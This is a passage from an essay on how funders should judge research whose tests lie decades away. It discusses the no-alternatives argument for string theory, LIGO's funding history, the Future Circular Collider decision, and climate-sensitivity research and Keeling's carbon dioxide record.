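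In *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the editors of Inference, Dawid argues that ordinary science already depends on this kind of reasoning. In the late 1990s, two teams' measurements of light from distant exploding stars suggested that the universe's expansion was accelerating. Astronomers agreed on this only after several years of ruling out other explanations, and they still had to assume that they had not overlooked one. Dawid says it is implausible that such reasoning has some value when there are data but loses all of it when there are none. This seems right, but the astronomers had measurements that could eliminate rival explanations, while string theorists have had to judge rival theories mostly by argument.

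### How much does a failed search prove?

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that few alternatives to a theory exist, in which case the theory has a 50% chance of being true. The funder gives the other 80% to the possibility that many alternatives exist, in which case the theory has only a 1% chance. Before anyone searches, the theory's chance of being true is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%.

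Physicists then search for years and find nothing. If few alternatives exist, this result was 90% likely. If many exist, it was still 60% likely, because theories are hard to find. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that few alternatives exist is now

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27.3%,

and the theory's chance is 0.273 × 0.5 + 0.727 × 0.01, or about 14.4%. Years of searching have added less than four percentage points. But if a search would have had only a 5% chance of failing when many alternatives existed, the theory's chance rises to 41%. The dispute is over that last number, which is how likely physicists were to find nothing when there was plenty to find.

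The calculation assumes that, for any given number of alternatives, the result of the search does not depend on whether the theory is true. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) make the same assumption in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They prove that, under a few further conditions, a failed search raises the theory's probability at least slightly for anyone who is not certain that there are infinitely many alternatives. The assumption seems reasonable, but it could fail if a true theory made faster progress and so attracted people who would otherwise have looked for a rival.

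A slight rise in a theory's probability is of little use to a funder. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof cannot guarantee a rise big enough to matter. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem: a failed search for alternatives is also evidence that the problem is too hard for present-day physicists, and it may support that conclusion more strongly than it supports the theory.

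The 60% in the example could arise if there is a 58% chance that the problem is so hard that any search would fail, and if a search among many alternatives would otherwise fail only 5% of the time. After the failed search, the chance that the problem is that hard rises from 58% to 88%, while the theory's chance rises from 10.8% to 14.4%.

Dawid agrees that a failed search proves little by itself, so he also needs the record of similar theories. If physicists who could find no alternatives have usually turned out to have the right theory, their failure to find any was probably not due to lack of ability. *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (Dawid 2021), his reply to Menon, argues that the starting probabilities needed for a significant result are plausible in a successful research field. In the example, a good enough record would justify a figure closer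 to 5% than to 60%.

### Has this reasoning worked before?

The Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass, is probably Dawid's best case. From the 1980s physicists were confident that nothing else could account for the data, and CERN found the Higgs particle in 2012. General relativity fits the pattern less well. Van Dongen (2021) notes in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* that Einstein was checking the theory against Mercury's orbit while he developed it, and that other theories were available at the time.

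A few successes do not make a good record. Oriti (2017) is a physicist who works on quantum gravity, the problem that string theory tries to solve. In *No alternative to proliferation*, he points out that Dawid would have to count the failures too, and show that the lack of alternatives was the main reason people trusted each theory. He also cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who finds that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine alternatives that later turned out to fit the same evidence equally well. Nobody seems to have done the full count, so a funder has little basis for choosing 5% over 60%.

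String theorists have also been overconfident before. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) recalls that in the 1980s they expected to calculate all the constants of particle physics from first principles, which they have not done. Later predictions that gravity would behave differently at distances below a millimetre, and that CERN would produce black holes, also failed. Yet Joe Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the chance that string theory is correct at 98.5%. Rovelli is a leading figure in loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival to string theory, but some defenders of string theory agree with him about the early promises. One of them, Zohar Komargodski, said on a podcast quoted in *This Week's Hype, etc* that the 1980s claims about soon explaining the electron's mass were "completely false".

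Rovelli argues that each failed prediction should lower confidence in string theory, because a success would have raised it. How much confidence should fall depends on how firmly the theory made the prediction. Suppose experimenters had a 5% chance of finding a new particle if string theory was false and a 90% chance if it was true. Finding nothing would then cut the theory's probability from 14.4% to 1.7%. If the 90% were instead 30%, the probability would fall only to 11%. Few of the failed predictions followed strictly from string theory, so the second case is probably closer to the real one, though by the same reasoning a success would have been weaker evidence for the theory.

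### Who was looking for alternatives?

Rovelli also rejects the claim that string theory has no alternatives. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, which applies quantum mechanics to space and time without trying to unify the forces, call their own theory "the only game in town". Each side is right given its assumptions about what a good theory must do. A funder who requires a single theory of all the forces will see fewer options than one who wants only a quantum theory of gravity.

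Oriti thinks that "no alternatives" usually describes a consensus, which physicists reach partly for social reasons. Citing the consensus as evidence then strengthens it without anyone having examined it. He adds that a fair comparison of how fast rival theories are progressing must account for the time, people and money each has had. He recommends developing as many alternatives as possible, especially when there are no experiments.

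Funders' decisions affect how thoroughly physicists search for alternatives to string theory. If nearly all the money goes to string theory, physicists will probably find no alternative, even if many exist. If the chance of finding none is 95% when few alternatives exist and 90% when many do, a failed search raises the theory's probability only from 10.8% to 11.2%. So a funder who pays only for string theory cannot then treat the lack of rivals as a good reason to keep paying for it. Dawid (2020) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue rival programmes rather than suppress them.

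### Worth funding without being probable

A theory can be worth developing even if it is probably wrong. The programme in the earlier calculation was worth its $40 million with a 5% chance of success. If the right theory of gravity were worth as much as that programme's payoff, a theory with a 10.8% chance would also justify that spending, even before anyone had looked for alternatives. Whether the probability should be 14% or 41% would then affect how much funding string theory got compared with its rivals, but not whether it got any.

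Physicists have used Dawid's kind of argument for this more modest purpose. In 1960 J. J. Sakurai proposed a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. There were plenty of data, but he could not derive exact predictions to compare with them. Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, shows that Sakurai instead pointed to unexpected connections between the theory and other problems. Sakurai admitted that serious faults kept the theory from being right as it stood. He wanted to persuade other physicists that it was worth investigating, which did not require showing that it was probably true.

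Dawid accepts that there are practical reasons to work on a theory, such as its being the easiest to develop, but he thinks they matter little unless the rival theories are about equally promising. For him, the best reason to commit to a theory is that it is likely to be right. That may be true for one physicist choosing a career, but it is less true for a funder, who can support several theories at once. Kitcher's chemists did better as a group when some of them used a method that everyone thought less likely to work.

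String theorists now talk more about whether their theory is worth pursuing. In his recent essay, Dawid says that they were too confident in the 1990s about completing the theory and that most of them have since become more cautious in public. But he maintains that the case for the theory looks no weaker than it did 25 years ago. The passage of those 25 years could strengthen or weaken the case. Physicists have had longer to look for alternatives, so their failure to find them is stronger support for string theory. But they have also failed to finish string theory, which suggests that the problem is very hard, and the harder the problem is, the less support that failure to find alternatives provides.

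### How much money and how many posts?

There seem to be no good figures on how much funding string theory and its rivals receive. In *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016), the physicist who blogs as 4gravitons reports looking for numbers on people or funding by subfield and finding that nobody seemed to collect them. The partial figures that exist are mostly American and old.

*News From NSF THY*, another of Woit's posts, gives data from an NSF presentation. In fiscal 2008 the agency spent $11.68 million on theory in high-energy physics, including cosmology. String theory received 11 of the 25 group grants and 12 of the 46 individual grants, just under a third of all grants. The post does not give the size of each grant, and it has no category for loop quantum gravity, which may have got money from another NSF programme. According to Woit's *Are they wrong?*, the US Department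 of Energy spent far more, $67 million in fiscal 2012, but that figure covers all its theoretical and computational physics, not only string theory. Private foundations add a good deal more.

There is better information about jobs, because physicists post news of appointments on a "rumor mill" website and the physicist Erich Poppitz has compiled them. 4gravitons' *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024) summarises his figures for permanent American posts in particle theory from 1994 to 2017. In 1999 string theorists got more of these posts than everyone else combined. Their share began to fall in the mid-2000s and then varied between a tenth and a quarter. The number of hires is small, and *Latest from the Rumor Mill*, again by Woit, describes a fall from about ten string theorists hired a year to about two, and then to one.

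Woit says that for forty years, exaggerated claims for string theory have made it hard for people with very different ideas to get jobs and funding. Poppitz's hiring data support Woit more for the late 1990s than for later years. But the data cannot show how many people gave up on a rival theory because they saw no future in it, and Poppitz had to use his own judgement about who counted as a string theorist. 4gravitons suggests that critics are really objecting to "string friendliness". Leading string theorists have moved on to other topics but still influence which ideas other physicists take seriously, and their students get hired more easily.

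In 2015 the main conference for physicists who try to connect string theory with observable particles had 130 participants, and the one for loop quantum gravity had 190. If a funder cares about string theory as a description of nature, it may have no more active supporters than loop quantum gravity, its main rival, because most other string theorists work on something else.

### Returns in mathematics and other physics

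By 4gravitons' count, most talks at Strings 2015, the field's main conference, were about quantum field theory. Many string theorists use strings as a tool for understanding quantum field theories, which experiments already support, and the results do not depend on whether strings exist. Other physicists have used string theory's mathematics to shorten calculations about particles and drawn on its extra dimensions for ideas about dark matter. Even Hossenfelder thinks the work on quantum field theory should continue, although she says it has nothing to do with string theory as a theory of gravity.

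String theory has also helped mathematicians. In 1991 the physicist Philip Candelas and three colleagues used mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory, to predict how many curves of various kinds lie on a certain six-dimensional shape. For one kind their answer was 317,206,375. Two mathematicians had calculated a different number by computer, but they then found an error in their program, and the corrected result matched the physicists' prediction.

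A funder could count results like this at a review without waiting for a test of string theory, but they are not much evidence that the theory is true. Dawid himself declines to use mathematical fertility as a fourth argument, because nobody has explained why a theory that leads to new mathematics should be more likely to describe the world. He suggests that nineteenth-century mathematicians learned a lot by imagining spaces with many dimensions precisely because they were going beyond what seemed physically realistic.

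If a funder rewards these returns, theorists also have a reason to concentrate on them. Joseph Conlon, who works on connecting string theory to observation, complained in a comment on the 2016 4gravitons post that people choose the more formal topics because they want to be "permanently safe" from data. He was criticising a rival part of his own field, so he may have been unfair about their motives, but the incentive exists either way. A funder who wants better mathematics or a better understanding of quantum field theory can judge string theorists against others who do that work. A funder who wants to know how gravity behaves at short distances would have to set money aside for that question and divide it among string theory and its rivals, since otherwise the money will tend to go to the theorists with the quickest results.

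## Predictions tested decades later, and the next particle collider

A funder who sets money aside for theories of gravity still has to decide how long to keep paying. People who recommend patience often point to three predictions in physics that experimenters confirmed decades later, well after a ten-year funding deadline would have passed. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. Several theorists described the Higgs mechanism in 1964, and CERN found the particle it implies, the Higgs boson, in 2012. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and two American detectors detected one in 2015.

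But funders needed less patience than the gaps of 26, 48 and 99 years suggest, because for much of that time nobody was paying for a search.

### What happened during the wait

Certain atomic nuclei give off an electron when they decay. Physicists expected every electron from the same kind of decay to have the same energy, but most had less, and Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, carried off the rest. In 1934 Enrico Fermi built a theory of the decay around the neutrino, and it accounted for the range of energies. That same year Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos would pass through matter so easily that nobody could hope to detect one. They did not foresee nuclear reactors, which produce neutrinos in vast numbers. Cowan and Reines put their detector next to a reactor that the US government had built to make material for nuclear weapons.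 By then physicists had been using the neutrino in their calculations for twenty years at almost no cost.

The Higgs mechanism also proved useful before anyone found the particle. Theorists used it to combine electromagnetism with the weak force, which causes the kind of decay that puzzled Pauli. The combined theory predicted two heavy particles, the W and the Z, and CERN found both in 1983. The theory did not predict the mass of the Higgs boson, but the historian of physics Michael Riordan recalls in *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky* that by the mid-1990s the particle seemed likely to turn up at energies within reach of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Theorists had also shown that, without a Higgs boson or some substitute, the theory would give probabilities above 100% at about those energies. So when governments paid for the LHC, they could be fairly sure that it would find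 something.

Einstein wrote in 1916 that gravitational waves would never play a significant part in physics. Weiss (2017), in his Nobel lecture *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*, shows why that was reasonable at the time. The waves from two colliding trains would change distances 300 kilometres away by about one part in 10⁴². Two sun-like stars orbiting each other once a day would take about ten trillion years to spiral together. Nobody tried to detect the waves until after a conference in 1957. In the 1970s, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found two dense stars orbiting each other every eight hours. The orbit was shrinking at the rate relativity predicts for stars losing energy to gravitational waves. Physicists therefore had good evidence that the waves existed, and knew of one source, well before Congress paid for a large detector.

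### How LIGO survived without a detection

That detector was LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, which has one site in Louisiana and another in Washington State. At each site a laser beam splits in two, and the halves travel down perpendicular arms four kilometres long and bounce back from mirrors. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other, so the beams return slightly out of step. The expected change in length is about a thousandth of the width of a proton.

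The field had started badly. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that aluminium bars in his laboratories were picking up several gravitational waves a day. If they came from the centre of our galaxy, the galaxy would have turned all its mass into waves within a few million years. About a dozen groups built similar detectors, and none could confirm his result. Rainer Weiss was developing the laser method at MIT with military money. He lost that funding during the Vietnam War, when the armed forces could fund only research relevant to their mission. Reviewers at other agencies doubted that his method would work.

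NSF began paying Caltech and MIT to develop it in 1979. An early report, Physics Today's *Searching for gravity waves with interferometers*, put the cost of full-sized detectors at $50 million to $60 million and suggested they could be running by 1991. They cost almost $300 million to build and began observing in 2002.

*Dissonant Chords* (Bartusiak, 2000) describes how LIGO nearly ended before construction. NSF thought the first plans were premature, but two of its officials kept funding development while the physicists improved them. In 1986 the agency convened a panel that included Richard Garwin, a prominent critic of Weber who had publicly questioned whether LIGO was worth building so soon. After a week of hearings and much argument, the panel unanimously backed the project. It recommended building both detectors from the start, because one alone could produce no useful science, and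 putting a single director in charge.

By 1990 LIGO's price was $211 million, twice NSF's astronomy budget, and many astronomers wanted the money for telescopes. Tony Tyson, who had once searched for gravitational waves himself, told Congress that LIGO would need up to 100,000 times the sensitivity of Caltech's prototype to produce important astronomical results. The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson wondered whether anyone would care about the project without Einstein's name on it. Joe Silk, who later co-wrote the *Nature* article defending testability in physics, complained that any real astronomy would have to wait for a second, much more expensive detector. LIGO would test a falsifiable prediction, but the objections about cost and timing remained.

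Congress removed the construction money in 1990 and left $500,000 for development. AIP's *LIGO* (1999) recounts that the House tried to do the same in 1991, but the Senate provided the full $23.5 million request, and the final bill kept it. Scientific merit was only part of the reason. LIGO's director, Robbie Vogt, had spent hours explaining curved space to a Louisiana senator, who supported the project strongly, especially once his state got one of the detectors.

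In 1994 the Senate, worried about poor management, withheld the next year's money for LIGO until NSF's governing board approved a new plan. According to AIP's *Good News for NSF's Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994), the board then authorised $365.4 million, of which $296.7 million was for construction and development and $68.7 million was for commissioning and running the detectors until 2001. LIGO's new head, Barry Barish, was available because Congress had just cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. He hired several of the collider's staff.

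In *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, II*, Barish (2017) explains that the team promised NSF a detector in two steps. Detection would be "possible" with the first version and "probable" only with the second, which would use the same buildings and vacuum pipes. NSF also agreed to keep the key engineers working on the second version while the first was running, a decision Barish considers crucial to LIGO's success.

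The first version ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. But it became more sensitive with each of its six data runs and reached its design sensitivity in 2006, according to LIGO's *Timeline*. NSF's board had approved the second version in 2004, and the agency spent more than $200 million on it. On 14 September 2015, during one of the second version's first test runs, the two sites recorded the same signal from black holes that collided 1.3 billion years ago, with seven milliseconds between the detections. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Unlocking the Secrets of the Universe* (2016) puts NSF's total spending by then at about $1.1 billion.

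NSF could judge LIGO's progress by how small a change in length its detectors could measure. That was a much better test than whether LIGO had found a wave, which the project would have failed at a review in 2010. The sensitivity test worked because theorists could estimate how strong the waves would be, which showed roughly how much more sensitive the detectors had to become. The gravity theorists cannot offer their funder a similar estimate.

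The critics were right that the first version of LIGO was not sensitive enough. Its supporters expected this too, but they disagreed with the critics about whether to build it anyway. Luck may also have helped. In Newsline's *A dream comes true* (2016), Barish points out that nobody had seen black holes of this kind as heavy as the pair LIGO detected, and heavier pairs produce stronger waves.

### The predictions that nobody lists

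While leading LIGO, Barish also ran a detector in Italy, the size of a football pitch, used to search for magnetic monopoles, which are particles with only a north or only a south magnetic pole. In 1931, a year after Pauli proposed the neutrino, Paul Dirac suggested that monopoles might exist, but nobody has found one. Barish told Bartusiak that the two searches were very similar but that gravitational waves were "more solid" theoretically.

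Some failures came from the same reasoning as the successes. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from its expected path, inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed a planet between it and the sun. No such planet exists, and explaining the orbit required Einstein's new theory of gravity. Pauli made the same kind of guess when he proposed an unseen particle to account for missing energy.

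The most expensive recent disappointment involves naturalness. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, the effects of other particles should push the Higgs boson's mass far above its measured value unless enormous contributions happen to cancel almost exactly. Naturalness is the expectation that such a coincidence has a cause, and many theorists expected that cause to involve new particles light enough for the LHC to produce.

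Their favourite candidates were the undiscovered partners of known particles that Ellis and Silk wrote about. In supersymmetry, the theory that predicts these partners, each partner's effect on the Higgs mass would cancel most of the effect of its matching particle. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee had used similar reasoning in 1974 to estimate the mass of the charm quark, a few months before experimenters found it. But the LHC has found no partners. In many simple versions of supersymmetry, its results rule out a partner of the gluon, the particle that carries the strong force, with a mass up to about 16 times that of the Higgs boson. Heavier partners could still exist, but the heavier they are, the less of the coincidence they explain.

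Judging long waits by the neutrino, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves is survivorship bias, the mistake of looking only at the cases that succeeded. Those three successes would be a rate of 15% if physicists had made 20 predictions that would take at least 25 years to test, but 0.15% if they had made 2,000. The research programme in the earlier calculation broke even at a 4% chance of success, so a funder should support such predictions in the first case and reject them in the second, even though the successes are the same.

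Failed predictions are harder to count than confirmed ones because a failure often has no date. Physicists have looked for magnetic monopoles for decades without finding any, and they could go on looking. A fairer method would be to take every prediction made in, say, the 1930s and count how many had been confirmed by 1980, but someone would still have to decide which predictions were serious enough to include.

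A funder can learn more from what the three successful predictions had in common before anyone confirmed them. Physicists needed each one to keep a theory that already worked. Without the neutrino, energy would have disappeared during radioactive decay. Without the Higgs boson or a substitute, a theory that had correctly predicted the W and the Z would have broken down at high energies. Without gravitational waves, changes in gravity would have had to take effect everywhere at once, as in Newton's theory, which conflicts with relativity. Experimenters also knew roughly how powerful or sensitive their instruments needed to be. By contrast, the Standard Model works without supersymmetric partners, even if the Higgs mass looks like a coincidence, and theorists could always predict heavier partners.

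These features are only a rough guide, since they come from three cases chosen because they succeeded. The proposed planet inside Mercury's orbit had them too: Newton's theory was working very well, the problem with the orbit was real, and astronomers knew where to look. The planet did not exist, though the search took less than a century and cost less than a billion dollars.

### What the Future Circular Collider would test

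CERN's member states must now decide whether to pay for a much larger search. CERN (2026) announced in May that its governing Council had made the Future Circular Collider (FCC) the preferred next project, with a final decision due by 2028. The first phase would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, in a 91-kilometre tunnel under France and Switzerland. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts its cost at 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion, and the start of data collection at around 2045. A more powerful proton collider could use the same tunnel from the 2070s, but its cost is not yet known.

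If the first phase works as designed, it will measure the Higgs boson, the W, the Z and the top quark far more precisely than before. Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin (2026), in *Projet FCC du CERN*, distinguish these measurements from the signs of unknown physics that the data might reveal.

Suppose the Higgs boson's interaction with the Z boson is 1% weaker than the Standard Model predicts. A measurement with a standard error of 5% could not detect the difference. If the standard error were 0.2%, the difference would be five times the error, which is what particle physicists usually require before they announce a discovery. In many theories, the effect of new particles on the Higgs boson shrinks with the square of their mass, so an error 25 times smaller would reveal particles five times heavier. A 1% difference would show that the Standard Model was incomplete, but not what the new particles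 were. If every measurement matched the Standard Model, physicists would have ruled out many rival theories but discovered nothing new.

The collider therefore passes any reasonable test of verifiability, because thousands of physicists could check its results and any of those results might contradict the accepted theory. A funder who insists on testable research could support the FCC because it tests the Standard Model so thoroughly, or could agree with Hossenfelder that speculative theories are a poor reason to build an expensive machine. The funder cannot decide from testability alone whether the results are worth 15 billion francs.

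### The case for building it, and the alternatives

Even if the next collider finds no new particles, supporters have a good argument for building it. The Higgs boson is unlike any other known particle, and physicists have only begun to study it. The LHC is due to close in 2041, and a long gap after that would scatter the people who know how to build and run colliders. LIGO's experience supports this, since keeping its engineers through years without a detection helped its second version succeed. China has put its plans for a similar collider on hold, and its physicists hope to join CERN's.

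Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general, has been visiting European capitals to ask for money. In an October interview reported in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), he rejected the criticism that CERN has found nothing to match the Higgs boson since 2012, saying that a discovery that big comes only once every 50 or perhaps 100 years. This is a fair defence of the LHC, but it weakens the case for the FCC as a machine for discoveries. If such discoveries came at random, a 15-year run would have a 26% chance of producing one at the 50-year rate and a 14% chance at the 100-year rate. The true chance depends on what particles exist, which nobody knows.

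Riordan makes perhaps the strongest case against the FCC, though he is as keen as its supporters to have a machine that studies the Higgs boson. He doubts that countries outside CERN will pay the hoped-for third of the cost, since they paid just under 12% of the material costs of the LHC. He also fears that physicists will wait twenty years for a collider that governments may not finish. He wants CERN to prepare a cheaper machine. One option, LEP3, would put an electron–positron collider in the existing LHC tunnel for less than €5 billion. Two proposed straight colliders would cost about €10 billion each and reach higher energies than LEP3, but they carry more technical risk.

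Funding for the collider is far from certain. Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* reports that CERN expects its members' contributions to cover half the cost and hopes for €3 billion from the European Union. Private donors have pledged €860 million, and about 4 billion francs are still missing. Germany, the largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but opposes using the EU budget for it. Local campaigners object to the collider's electricity use, its carbon emissions and the eight million cubic metres of rock and soil CERN would have to dig out.

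At $19 billion, the first phase would cost about 17 times what NSF had spent on LIGO by 2016, ignoring inflation. At the $100,000 a year assumed earlier, the same money would pay 4,750 theorists for forty years, though the last few thousand would probably add much less than the first few hundred. Cancelling the collider would not necessarily free the money for other science. LIGO's supporters made the same point when astronomers asked for telescopes, because Congress was funding construction separately from NSF's regular budget. The EU's share could presumably go to other research, but members might keep theirs.

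Both sides can use the Superconducting Super Collider as a warning. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after construction had begun. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, argues that it would probably have found the Higgs boson years earlier, and that its collisions would have had about three times the energy of the LHC's, a level no machine has reached since. She thinks the LHC succeeded because its funders were willing to see it through, even though CERN lost about 800 permanent jobs in the process. A campaigner against the FCC told Swissinfo that the abandoned Texas project shows what can happen when a government starts something it cannot finish. Canelli's account suggests that stopping a large project late can sacrifice a great deal, which is also a reason to be sure of the funding before construction starts.

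2028 is a more useful checkpoint than any later one because slightly more than a third of the cost is for excavation. If the full collider proves too expensive, the Council would prefer a version about 15% cheaper, with two detectors instead of four and no study of the top quark. Fountas (2026), the Council's president, writes in *Regrouping for success* that the Council declined to develop other options in parallel, although managers will compare them on paper for governments that asked. Those governments should want a careful comparison with LEP3, a cheaper machine. If LEP3 could make most of the Higgs measurements that matter, the case for spending another 10 billion francs would rest on the extra precision and on a proton collider that nobody can yet build.

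## Climate research, where decisions come before the test

Governments have to make climate decisions before anyone can check the projections they rely on, whereas they can wait for a collider's results because nobody has to act on the mass of an undiscovered particle. A government deciding whether to approve a coal plant, or how high to build a sea wall, cannot wait to see how warm the world is in 2100. Funders of climate research therefore need to know which parts of a projection researchers can test sooner, and whether research can improve a decision without settling the question.

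A climate projection gives the warming to expect if greenhouse gases and other influences follow a certain path. Modellers often check whether a model reproduces past warming, but this is a fairly weak test because they may have adjusted the model with that record in mind. Comparing a projection with warming that happened after it was published is a better test.

### Old projections and later warming

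*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections with five records of global temperature, from the year each was published until 2017 or until the projection ended. Fourteen came from 11 papers published from 1970 to 1993, and one came from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Ten passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

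But a modeller can understand the climate well and still get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much coal people will burn. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, which allows for the change in forcing, the extra energy that human activity adds to each square metre of the planet. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so they calculated

implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

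Suppose a model projected 0.9 degrees of warming from a 1.8-watt increase in forcing, but forcing grew by only 1.2 watts and the planet warmed by 0.6 degrees. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the model still passes because the formula gives 1.85 degrees for both the model and the real planet.

On this comparison, 14 of the 17 passed. These included two scenarios that NASA climatologist James Hansen published in 1988, both of which had projected too much warming. His third scenario failed, although it came from the same model. It assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000, and the formula works badly when the assumed path is so far from the real one.

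The result is good evidence that the models had the basic physics right, but it is weaker than 14 out of 17 sounds. Some of the projections share a model, and a projection with wide margins of error passes more easily. Several models from the 1970s also got the temperature right because two mistakes cancelled out. They ignored the time oceans take to warm, which raised the projected warming, and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which lowered it.

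Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because they had only ten years of data to test it against, and natural ups and downs in temperature hide the trend over so short a period. A funder with a ten-year deadline would have had the same problem testing most of the earlier projections. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, adds that even the good results leave future warming uncertain, because climate sensitivity is not known precisely.

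### Clouds and ice ages

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. Clouds are the main reason it is hard to estimate, as shown by the average model values that Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016) use in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*. Doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.7 watts per square metre, and the Earth radiates an extra 3.2 watts per square metre into space for each degree it warms. If nothing else changed, the doubling would therefore warm the planet by 3.7 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.2 degrees.

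Other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps 1.6 watts per degree. Melting snow and ice add 0.3, and clouds add 0.35 by trapping heat. A change in how temperature falls with height removes 0.6. The planet then loses only 3.2 + 0.6 − 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.35 = 1.55 watts for each degree, and the warming is 3.7 ÷ 1.55, or 2.4 degrees.

That leaves the sunlight reflected by clouds, especially low ones. If warming thins them enough to let in another 0.35 watts per degree, sensitivity rises to 3.1 degrees. At 0.70 watts it is 4.4 degrees, and at 1.05 it is 7.4. Each equal increase in the cloud effect adds more warming than the last, so a modest uncertainty about clouds becomes a large uncertainty about warming at the dangerous end of the range.

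Without waiting a century, researchers can use satellites to see how low clouds respond when the sea beneath them is unusually warm. They then have to assume that clouds will respond to lasting global warming much as they do to a warm season in one region.

Researchers can use past climates to test the whole system at once. Air trapped in polar ice shows that carbon dioxide was around 200 parts per million in the ice ages and 280 in the warm periods between them. Suppose that this difference, together with the sunlight reflected by the ice sheets and some smaller effects, reduced forcing by 8 watts per square metre. With a sensitivity of 3 degrees, the planet should have been 8 × 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 6.5 degrees, colder. With a sensitivity of 6, it should have been 13 degrees colder, which is far more than the geological evidence suggests. This calculation is crude, since clouds and ice may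 respond differently in a cold world, but researchers can do it without waiting for future warming.

### Forty years with the same range

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007 and lowered it back to 1.5 in 2013.

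A funder in 1995 who judged the field by whether the range was narrowing would have found it unchanged after sixteen years and a great deal of computing. A rule that required near-term progress would have meant ending the funding, or at least moving the money to something that was getting results.

The range narrowed in 2020, when Sherwood and colleagues' *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* combined the record of warming since the nineteenth century, evidence from past climates, and studies of individual processes such as clouds. It found that a sensitivity below 2 degrees was hard to reconcile with any of the three, and that the cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5. Its main calculation gives a two-in-three chance that sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 degrees. The IPCC adopted a similar range the following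 year. But UNIAN's *Летняя жара усилится, поскольку глобальное потепление приближается к 2°C* reported in 2026 that Hansen still thinks many scientists underestimate sensitivity.

The funder in 1995 could hardly have predicted this from any one line of evidence. If three independent estimates each have a standard error of 1 degree, their average has a standard error of 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.58 degrees. Each group of researchers could therefore have seemed stuck while the field as a whole was collecting the evidence it needed for a more precise estimate. Some of the gain in precision also came from a longer temperature record, which existed because people had kept measuring.

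The width of the range was also a poor proxy because it did not reflect how much evidence supported the range. Charney's panel had only a handful of early models and relied heavily on judgement. By 1995 much more evidence supported the same range. That year the IPCC also concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate. This was arguably the field's most important finding yet, but it did not narrow the range.

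None of this proves that the money was well spent. The funder might have been right to pay for fewer new models and more measurements, and a narrower range is of little use unless it changes somebody's decision. But the later work on clouds and past climates probably depended on people and data that the field would have lost if funding had stopped in 1995, and in that case stopping would have been a mistake.

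### Keeling's record and the demand for discoveries

In 1958 Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Within a few years he had shown that the level falls and rises each year as northern plants grow and decay, and that it climbs steadily from year to year. Other laboratories could check his figures with their own instruments. Few research projects are easier to verify, yet Keeling spent much of his career trying to keep this one funded.

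Keeling called his memoir *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (Keeling, 1998), and the penalties were his struggles with the officials who controlled his funding. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) adds details from his files. Its second author is his son Ralph, who took over the programme.

Cuts ordered by Congress interrupted the measurements in 1964. A year later, a report to the president that Keeling helped write recommended that the US Weather Bureau "and its collaborators" continue measuring for several decades. Within weeks, a manager at the Bureau invited a Swedish expert to help set up a separate programme, in a letter that did not mention the collaborators. The manager told Keeling that creative scientists like him could then devote themselves to other questions. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at NSF and at NOAA, the US agency for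 oceans and the atmosphere, tried to move all such measurements to NOAA. The Department of Energy stepped in to support Keeling, but at one point required two new discoveries a year.

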